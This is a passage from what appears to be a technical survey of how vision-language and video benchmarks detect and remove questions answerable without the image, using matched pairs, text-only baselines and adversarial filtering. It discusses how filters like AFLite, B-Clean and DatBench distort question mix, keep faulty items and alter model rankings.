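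These items require the correct frame order, at least for GPT-5. Song and colleagues found that shuffling the frames usually made little difference on other video benchmarks. Without video, GPT-5 scored 9.4% on question pairs because its answers were inconsistent. It received the same text both times and would have scored zero if it had always given the same answer.

A model with an independent 77.3% chance of getting each item right would get all four right only 36% of the time, which is lower than GPT-5's 46.3%. The gap between 77.3% and 46.3% is therefore not enough to show that shortcuts often drive single-answer accuracy, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

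A better check is how often a model gets exactly one answer in a question pair right. With two possible answers, this means it gave the same answer to both videos. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between the single-answer score and the question-pair score. For GPT-5, it is 38%, close to the 35% that independent errors would produce. For Keye-VL-1.5, a small open model, it is 76%, compared with 49% for independent errors. Keye-VL-1.5 therefore tends to repeat its answer whichever video it sees, but GPT-5's results show little sign of this.

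People got all four items right in 98.2% of the sets, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, did so in 48.2%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sampled the videos. The average video lasts 8.5 seconds, so a model given one frame per second has to judge speed or force from eight or nine frames. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 56.2%, but at ten it fell to 49.7%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

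Total scores on matched items still depend on the mix of questions. In TimeBlind, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on recognising events (58.3% to 49.5%), but trailed it on properties such as speed (32.4% to 37.3%) and on relations between events (48.4% to 58.3%). The three kinds are about equally common. If events made up more than about 46% of the sets, and the other two kinds shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have the higher total.

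*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces MVP, a much larger test with 55,000 items from nine sources. Each item has a partner with a similar video, the same question and the opposite answer, and a model must get both right to get credit. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%, while random guessing would score 25%.

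The larger size comes with less control. Meta FAIR, which released MVP, notes in its *Leaderboard* that the videos were paired automatically. Two existing videos that look alike may still differ in ways unrelated to the question. Because each pair has only one question, a model might use such a difference to choose an answer without reading the question.

### Matched recordings

Recordings can also be matched to rule out a shortcut that images don't have, which is answering from the spoken words alone. If an actor says the same sentence once sincerely and once sarcastically, the two transcripts are identical. A model that uses only the words, whether it is given the transcript or the recording, can't get both right if it answers consistently.

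For audio without speech, Cheng and Lerch made pairs of music recordings that differ only in which instrument enters first. The artificial silences in these recordings are a drawback, because a model may fail on unusual recordings for reasons unrelated to the question.

### Four questions about each image

An experiment from June 2026 kept the images fixed and changed how the questions were written. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. The generator always received the image, but the text that came with it varied:

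- For the question-guided version, it received the original question and rewrote it to be harder and more dependent on the image.
- For the subquestion-guided version, it combined several simpler questions about what the image shows, all written in one pass.
- For the multi-signal version, it combined the original question with simpler questions written one at a time in a conversation, plus a summary of that conversation.
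- For the vision-grounded version, it received only the image.

Eleven models answered the questions with the images. Six of them, all fairly small open models, also answered them without the images, and the table gives averages for those six. Human reviewers checked the generator's answers, and the last column shows how many they corrected.

| Questions | With image | Without image | Input gain | Answers corrected |
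|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 6.4% | 43.9 | – |
| Question-guided | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5 | 21.9% |
| Subquestion-guided | 33.2% | 5.7% | 27.5 | 11.7% |
| Multi-signal | 38.7% | 7.7% | 30.9 | 11.9% |
| Vision-grounded | 18.2% | 3.0% | 15.2 | 42.8% |

The text given to the generator made only a small difference to how many questions the models could answer without the image. The text-only score was 7.7% for the multi-signal questions, which were written with the most text, and 3.0% for those written from the image alone. The score was higher with more text, as expected, but it was only 3.5% for the question-guided version, which also drew on existing text.

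The scores with the image varied much more, and the loss of text shortcuts can't explain most of that variation. Accuracy was 20.5 points lower on the vision-grounded questions than on the multi-signal ones when models had the image, but less than five points lower when they didn't. The vision-grounded questions are probably harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the image when it wrote them, yet reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers. Singla and colleagues describe the lower scores as a sign that the new questions resist textual shortcuts, but they acknowledge that accuracy could fall for other reasons, which is why they ran the models without images.

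The text-only scores are also weaker evidence about the original questions than they seem. Some of the images come from AI2D and ScienceQA, on which language models had scored far above chance without images. Those models chose from answer options, whereas here a judge marked open answers. Some models here may also have declined to answer without an image. Singla and colleagues didn't run the proprietary models without images, mainly because of the cost, so stronger models could score higher without them.

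All eleven models did worst on the vision-grounded questions. The proprietary models scored between 27.3% and 35.9% on them. Most of the small open models scored between 10.0% and 15.9%, but Qwen3.5-9B had the highest score, 42.0%. The results don't support a general claim that open models depend more on text.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether worked examples would help. When they gave the models the simpler questions behind each subquestion-guided item, along with the answers, accuracy rose by an average of 18.0 points. They take this as evidence that the models had failed to combine the visual information. But the answers describe the same image in words, so the examples also gave the models some of that information directly.

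Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each version of the questions, using 440 of the images, and tested it on the other 100. The training rewarded correct answers in the right format.

| Training and test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question-guided | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Subquestion-guided | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Multi-signal | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Vision-grounded | 21.5% | 39.3% |

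On 200 questions from other sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, so the models learned something more general than the habits of one question writer. Singla and colleagues also conclude that training reduced the models' reliance on text, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report these results only with the images. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, training raised a model's accuracy almost as much without the video as with it. Testing the trained Qwen models without the images would show whether their accuracy also rose on text alone.

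### When the picture, the prompt and general knowledge disagree

A wrong answer in a matched pair doesn't show what the model relied on instead of the picture. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *VTK-Bench*, using 300 sets of items in which the picture, a statement in the prompt and general knowledge each support a different answer. Suppose a picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt states that it has six, and drones usually have four. The answer "eight" suggests that the model used the picture, "six" that it used the prompt, and "four" that it used general knowledge.

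Before the conflict test, each model had to choose the typical answer in two checks, one where the picture, prompt and general knowledge all agreed and one with no picture. Models passed both checks on 94% to 98% of the sets. The table shows six of the eleven open models.

| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the prompt | Followed general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
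| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge misleads models more often than false statements in the prompt do. All eleven models chose the typical answer more often than the one stated in the prompt. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, larger ones more often gave the answer shown in the picture.

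However, the typical answer is always option A, while the picture's answer and the prompt's answer swap places between B and C. A is also the correct choice in both preliminary checks, so a model that always answered "A" would pass both and then appear to rely entirely on general knowledge. No model did this, but even a mild preference for the first option would inflate the last column. Rotating all three options would show how much of the result comes from their position.

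The checks also don't establish that a model can read the unusual picture. A model that can't count eight propellers may answer "four" as its best guess, not because it ignored the picture. Asking about the same picture without the false statement would help separate the influence of the prompt from the other two causes, poor vision and reliance on general knowledge. To separate those two, a designer could use an unfamiliar object with eight similar parts, since it has no typical number of parts.

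### Editing traces and missing pairs

Designers often edit or generate pictures to get close matches, and this can create a new shortcut. Suppose a designer erases the cat from each of 500 photographs and asks "Is there a cat?" about both versions. The answer is "yes" for every original and "no" for every edited picture, so a model can get every pair right by detecting the editing. Adding a second question with the opposite answers, such as "Is the sofa empty?", makes "yes" correct for half of the questions about edited pictures. A model that detects the editing then also has to read the question, but it still doesn't have to recognise a cat. A better remedy is to edit both pictures, for example by erasing the cat from one and a cushion from the other.

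Question templates also make a test narrow, even when matched pairs stop a model from guessing the answer. If every set asks whether something speeds up and whether it slows down, a model needs to learn only one distinction to do well on hundreds of items.

Designers can't make matched pairs for every ability. They can easily find two similar photographs with different numbers of chairs, but it is much harder to find two versions of a historical photograph with different answers to "Why did this building collapse?" A benchmark made only of matched items will therefore tend to favour questions about presence, colour, number, position and order. Its scores can be good evidence that a model uses the picture for those questions, but they are little evidence of the expert reasoning that benchmarks such as MMMU are supposed to measure.

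## Removing flawed questions: what filtering fixes and what it distorts

Designers can't build matched items for every ability, so many start from an existing benchmark and delete the questions that seem too easy to guess. This needs no new images and can greatly lower text-only scores. But a filter can remove valid questions that a model happened to guess correctly, change the mix of question types, and leave a larger share of questions that are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers.

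### Removing the most predictable items in rounds

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it on a set of commonsense language problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several larger datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
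2. Split these items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the answers from the numbers, and have it predict the answers in the other part. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were right. An item that the classifiers got right in 45 of 50 attempts scores 90%.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold.
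5. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Repeating the rounds matters because each removal changes which remaining items are predictable. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, AFLite lowered the language model RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. It scored 88.3% with a random subset of the same size, so having less training data explains only about four points of the 30-point drop.

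The drop doesn't show that all the removed items had shortcuts. AFLite's classifiers use both sentences, so they also flag items that are simply easy. People's accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples. Two other results are better evidence that filtering removed at least some shortcuts. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. And on one group of test items that defeat simple word matching, RoBERTa scored 46.3% after training on the filtered data, 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, and 19.6% after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered one.

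Brown and colleagues adapted the method to visual benchmarks. Their Iterative Bias Pruning scores items with a text-only probe, so it won't remove an item merely because its picture is easy to interpret. The designer removes a batch of the highest-scoring items, retrains the probe on the rest, and repeats until a fixed number of items have been removed or no score exceeds a threshold. Designers can rank items by the probe's score or by its improvement over the untrained model. Ranking by improvement targets patterns in the test set and mostly keeps questions that the model could already answer from general knowledge.

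### Random removal as a control

A smaller test set gives noisier scores, so input gain can rise or fall by chance after filtering. Brown and colleagues therefore compared each filter with randomly removing the same number of questions.

The main result uses filters written by hand for each question type in VSI-Bench. One filter uses how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions (54%), and the rest form VSI-Bench-Debiased. The table shows the input gain of LLaVA-Video-7B after training on 10,000 similar questions.

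| Filter | Questions removed | Input gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning, same share of each question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Iterative pruning, same number per type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Iterative pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |

Filtering raised the trained LLaVA-Video's gain from seeing the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, because its text-only score fell more (from 44.7% to 32.0%) than its score with the video (from 57.1% to 48.7%). Chance doesn't explain this increase, since the gains after ten random removals had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Cambrian-S's gain rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with 19.4 under random removal. The gains of five other models changed much less, by −0.5 to +2.2 points. Cambrian-S and the trained LLaVA-Video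 had the highest text-only scores before filtering, so those scores had the most room to fall.

The filters also discarded some evidence of visual ability. The published averages imply that the trained LLaVA-Video scored 64.3% on the removed questions with the video and 55.5% without it, a gain of almost nine points.

Filtering VSI-Bench also changed its mix of questions. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy direction questions rose from 4.2% to 9.0% of the test, while medium ones fell from 7.4% to 2.3%. Removing questions at random from the whole benchmark doesn't reproduce this shift, so part of the wider gain could come from the new mix. However, removing the same share of every type keeps the mix unchanged, and the gain still rose to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 under random removal (third row of the table).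 Brown and colleagues released VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

Text patterns remained after filtering. Training on the 10,000 similar questions raised LLaVA-Video's score on VSI-Bench-Debiased by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 points without it. A filter can also create new patterns. If it drops every question about a dishwasher of average size, the remaining dishwashers are unusually large or small, and a model could learn to avoid guessing the average size. Brown and colleagues warn about this risk, but they didn't run the probe again on the filtered questions.

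On MMMU, where the probe had found few learnable patterns, pruning did no better than random removal. Pruning 100 of the 900 questions raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gain from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points from a thousand random removals of the same size. This is a weak test, though, because the same model's gain also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Which questions are removed depends largely on the choice of probe. The language model probe selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. If the two selections were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 39.

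### Counting the models that answer without the image

Most filters for vision-language benchmarks run existing models without the images and remove a question if enough of them get it right, rather than training a probe. *DatBench* did this with 27 models on nine groups of questions from 33 datasets. For most questions with open answers, it discards the item if even one model is correct, while for most multiple-choice and counting datasets the threshold is between four and eight models, to allow for guessing. The filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 items (54%). The share removed ranged from 16% for tables and diagrams to 72% for general questions about images.

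The 72% figure mostly describes VQA v2, which supplies 97% of the general questions. A VQA v2 question counts as answerable without the image if just one of the 27 models gets it right. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and any of these will count if one model says "yes" and another says "no". *DatBench* reports that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2 from language priors alone, but this figure is better read as an upper limit.

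This rule also works badly with matched items like the pairs in VQA v2. Suppose the question is "Is there a cat?" and only one of the two photographs shows a cat. If some models guess "yes" and others "no", the filter removes both items, although the pair was a good test. If all the models guess "yes", it removes only the cat photograph. If this happened to enough pairs, a model could score well on the remaining test by always answering "no".

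Several other rules can also discard many questions because of lucky guesses. Suppose a question has four options and no clues in its text, and each model guesses independently. If a rule uses several runs per model, assume the model repeats its first guess.

| Test set | Rule for removing an item | Sound items lost to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| DatBench (four-option items) | More than six of 27 models are right | 53% |
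| MMStar | Three or more of eight models are right | 32% |
| MMGist | Five models average above 50% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | At least three of four models are usually right | 5% |

*DatBench* sets a threshold of six correct models for four-option questions and describes it as above the level of random guessing. But 27 models guessing at random would give 6.75 correct answers on average, so a typical question would reach about that threshold by guessing alone. Requiring 12 correct models would reduce the share of questions lost to guessing to 2%.

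Actual losses may be much smaller, because models tend to make the same guesses and sometimes decline to answer. In *DatBench*'s spatial group, 5,004 of 8,462 items are multiple-choice driving questions with a threshold of one model. If models guessed independently, the filter would have removed nearly all of these questions, but it removed only 19% of the whole group.

For yes/no questions, *MMGist* sets a higher threshold of 80%. Its text-only filter removed 40.7% of 23,250 items. A second step removed items that 12 models answered correctly more than 90% of the time when given the image. Such items do little to separate current models, but they may still test vision well. CountBench, a counting test, lost 74.1% of its remaining items at this step. After a third step removed faulty items, *MMGist* retained 96.0% of the items from ZeroBench and 15.7% of those from MMMU. A plain average over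 the retained items therefore measures a different mix of abilities from an average over the original pool.

### Removing everything that any tested model answers

B-Clean, a method from Asadi and colleagues, is stricter. Evaluators run each model without the images, remove every question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compare the models with images on the rest. They can then train a text-only model on the removed questions and delete any remaining questions it can answer, but Asadi and colleagues skipped this optional step when they tested B-Clean on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

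The table adds two calculations of the share of questions that three models would remove. The first assumes that the models guess at random and independently. The second uses their real text-only scores but still assumes that one model's success on a question is unrelated to another's.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
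| Removed | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Expected from random guessing | 49% | 49% | 58% |
| Expected if successes were unrelated | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The guessing figures depend on the number of answer options. Asadi and colleagues report five options for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro. If MicroVQA had four options, lucky guesses would cause the filter to remove 58% of its sound questions. MMMU-Pro also has a version with up to ten options, which would lower its figure to as little as 27%.

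Even with five options, the rule would discard about half of a sound benchmark. The models scored well above chance on MicroVQA without images, so its text contains clues, but they mostly succeeded on different questions. If all three had answered the same questions correctly, the rule would have removed only about 45% of the set. It actually removed 77%, close to the 79% expected if the models' successes were unrelated. One explanation is that the text often lets models rule out some options but not identify the answer, so each guesses among the rest.

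The models score around the chance level of 20% on the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1 scores below it. With so few questions, random guessing could produce scores between about 15% and 25%. Filtering also lowers the scores, because B-Clean removed every question that a model guessed correctly without the image. A model that repeats its guesses when it gets the image will therefore get all the remaining questions wrong. This means chance is no longer a clear baseline, and a score of 15% doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can't interpret microscope images.

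B-Clean also removed most of the evidence that images help. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, a difference of 185. The 240 questions that B-Clean kept account for 37 of those 185. On the removed questions, images raised the model's accuracy from 57% to 75%.

The result for MMMU-Pro is more useful because it is good evidence that the models use images on the remaining questions. All three scored between 67% and 73% on these questions, far above chance, although none had answered them correctly without the images. The text-only score from that first run is zero by construction, so a second run without images would be needed to show how many of the questions the models can still guess.

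### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers survive

Filters tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers because models have difficulty matching those answers from the text. Suppose 5% of the questions in a five-option benchmark have wrong reference answers, and three models match them only by random guessing. B-Clean would remove 49% of these faulty questions. If it removed 77% of all questions, the faulty share would rise from 5% to 11%.

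Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect in text datasets. They changed AFLite to filter only the test items, then ran it with 18 models on four datasets. In the two datasets where five people had labelled every item, those people disagreed more often about the items that remained after filtering, and disagreement was higher when the filtering model was stronger. Some of these items may be good, difficult questions. But accuracy counts only one answer as correct even when two of the five people chose another, so comparisons between models come to depend on the most disputed labels.

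Checking the surviving items reduces this problem. Of the 8,831 items left after *MMGist*'s first two filters, people confirmed that 1,569 (18%) were faulty and removed them. *DatBench* had GPT-5.2 review items that every model got wrong when given the image, and told it to discard an item when in doubt. This removed 3% of all items but 42% of the spatial ones, mostly because the images weren't sharp enough. GPT-5.2 may also have discarded some valid hard questions, which *DatBench* considers an acceptable tradeoff.

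### Does filtering change the ranking?

Phang and colleagues found that rankings depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. On MNLI, a test of language inference with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and most differences between them were so small that a few items could change the ranking.

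Filtering especially disadvantaged the model used as the filter. Most models fell several places in the rankings when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Something similar happened when people wrote questions to make a particular model fail. In two rounds of one such dataset, most models scored about chance, but the targeted model, RoBERTa-Large, scored well below it. Among vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B did very badly on Video-Index after it was used to help screen the benchmark's items.

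There are several replies to this criticism. Phang and colleagues point out that noisier rankings are to be expected once only the hardest items remain. They suggest filtering with several different models so that no single model is most disadvantaged, although this takes more compute and doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels. B-Clean treats all the compared models alike, but Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the results with those of other models, because a model added later would still get credit for its lucky guesses, which the original models have lost. The hand-written filters for VSI-Bench avoid the problem because they use only answer statistics, not any model's guesses.

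B-Clean changed the ranking on two of three benchmarks, but each time only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were 0.4 points apart before filtering. The swap on MMMU-Pro is more notable because GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead, although Gemini's new lead is about five questions out of 428.

Asadi and colleagues interpret the changed rankings as a sign that answers models got from the text alone had inflated the original scores. The MMMU-Pro counts don't support this explanation of GPT-5.1's lead. On the 1,302 removed questions, GPT-5.1 got 29 fewer right than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the images but about 143 more with them. Its lead came from questions it did better on with the images, unless it had declined to answer more often without them.

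*DatBench* and *MMGist* report that filtering largely preserves model rankings. For *MMGist*, the rank correlation between the original and filtered versions was 0.98 across 27 models. But these models scored between 25% and 67% on the filtered set, and almost any reasonable selection of questions would rank models with such a wide spread of scores in the same order. *DatBench* likewise notes that even random subsets quickly reproduce the ranking of its own 27 models, because the stronger and weaker ones are so different.

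For its small version, *DatBench* also gives priority to items that models with higher overall scores tend to get right and lower-scoring models tend to get wrong. Items on which weaker models beat stronger ones are chosen last. This selection favours the existing ranking and spreads out the models' scores, so neither a preserved ranking nor a wider spread is independent evidence that the selected questions are better. On general questions, the range of scores grew from about 65–80% to 10–65%.

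Individual models can still shift considerably relative to each other. On *DatBench*'s original general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trailed Qwen3-VL-8B by 70.3% to 78.9%. It led by 62.1% to 59.8% on the full filtered version, then trailed again on the small version, by 56.8% to 63.7%. *DatBench* had also changed some answer formats and removed faulty items, so the text-only filter isn't necessarily responsible. Filtering therefore seems fairly unlikely to change broad rankings of very different models, but it may change the order of two similar ones.

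### Alternatives to deleting questions

Publishing the text-only score beside the full score keeps every question and takes only one more run, without images. For the trained LLaVA-Video, a full score of 57.1% and a text-only score of 44.7% are more informative about the original VSI-Bench than a single score of 48.7% on a smaller set with a different mix of questions. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between the two scores. But refusals can distort this difference, and an average doesn't show which questions are flawed.

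Designers can mark those questions instead of deleting them. Evaluators can then calculate scores with and without the marked questions, check whether leaving them out changes the mix of questions, and update the marks when newer models can answer more questions from the text. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* takes this approach, adding six checks to VLMEvalKit, a widely used program for testing vision-language models. The checks flag questions on which the image doesn't help, suspicious reference answers, uneven positions of the correct option and nearly identical distractors, among other problems.

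Such tools need checking too. An early version of this one filled in some missing model answers with the reference answer, which hid disagreements. Correcting the mistake increased the number of reference answers flagged as suspicious elevenfold.

Rewriting a question can preserve its subject. Brown and colleagues suggest that designers who find a predictable question can rewrite it, collect examples with more varied answers, or accept the bias. For size questions, designers could look for scenes with unusual beds instead of dropping questions about beds. Rewriting takes more work than deletion and can introduce errors, as it did when Singla and colleagues had a model write new questions.

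Private test sets make it harder for questions to leak into training data, and Asadi and colleagues recommend either private sets or regular renewal. But a private set can share patterns with public data, as the private questions in the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA apparently do. Renewal lets designers reapply a filter as models improve, and *DatBench* proposes a periodically recomputed version. Scores from different versions are comparable only if evaluators rerun the older models.

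### What benchmarks and evaluation tools do now

Many designers now check for text shortcuts before release, but they follow no common rule. MMStar, MMMU-Pro and *MMGist* all remove questions that models answer without the image, but they use different thresholds, as shown above. Some benchmarks, such as MMOU, also publish results with one input withheld. Le Bras and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, also remove items at random to check whether a filter did more than shrink the test. Asadi and colleagues don't report this check for B-Clean.

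Evaluation programs have been slower to include such checks. Degtiarev and colleagues, who added some to VLMEvalKit, knew of no similar checks already in that program or in LMMs-Eval, another common one. They note that these programs already save a model's answer to every question, but leaderboards reduce them to a single score. Their version can repeat a test without the images and produce a report on each question with one command. It also estimates how often a model would, by chance, do equally well with and without the image, which most of the filters described here don't do.
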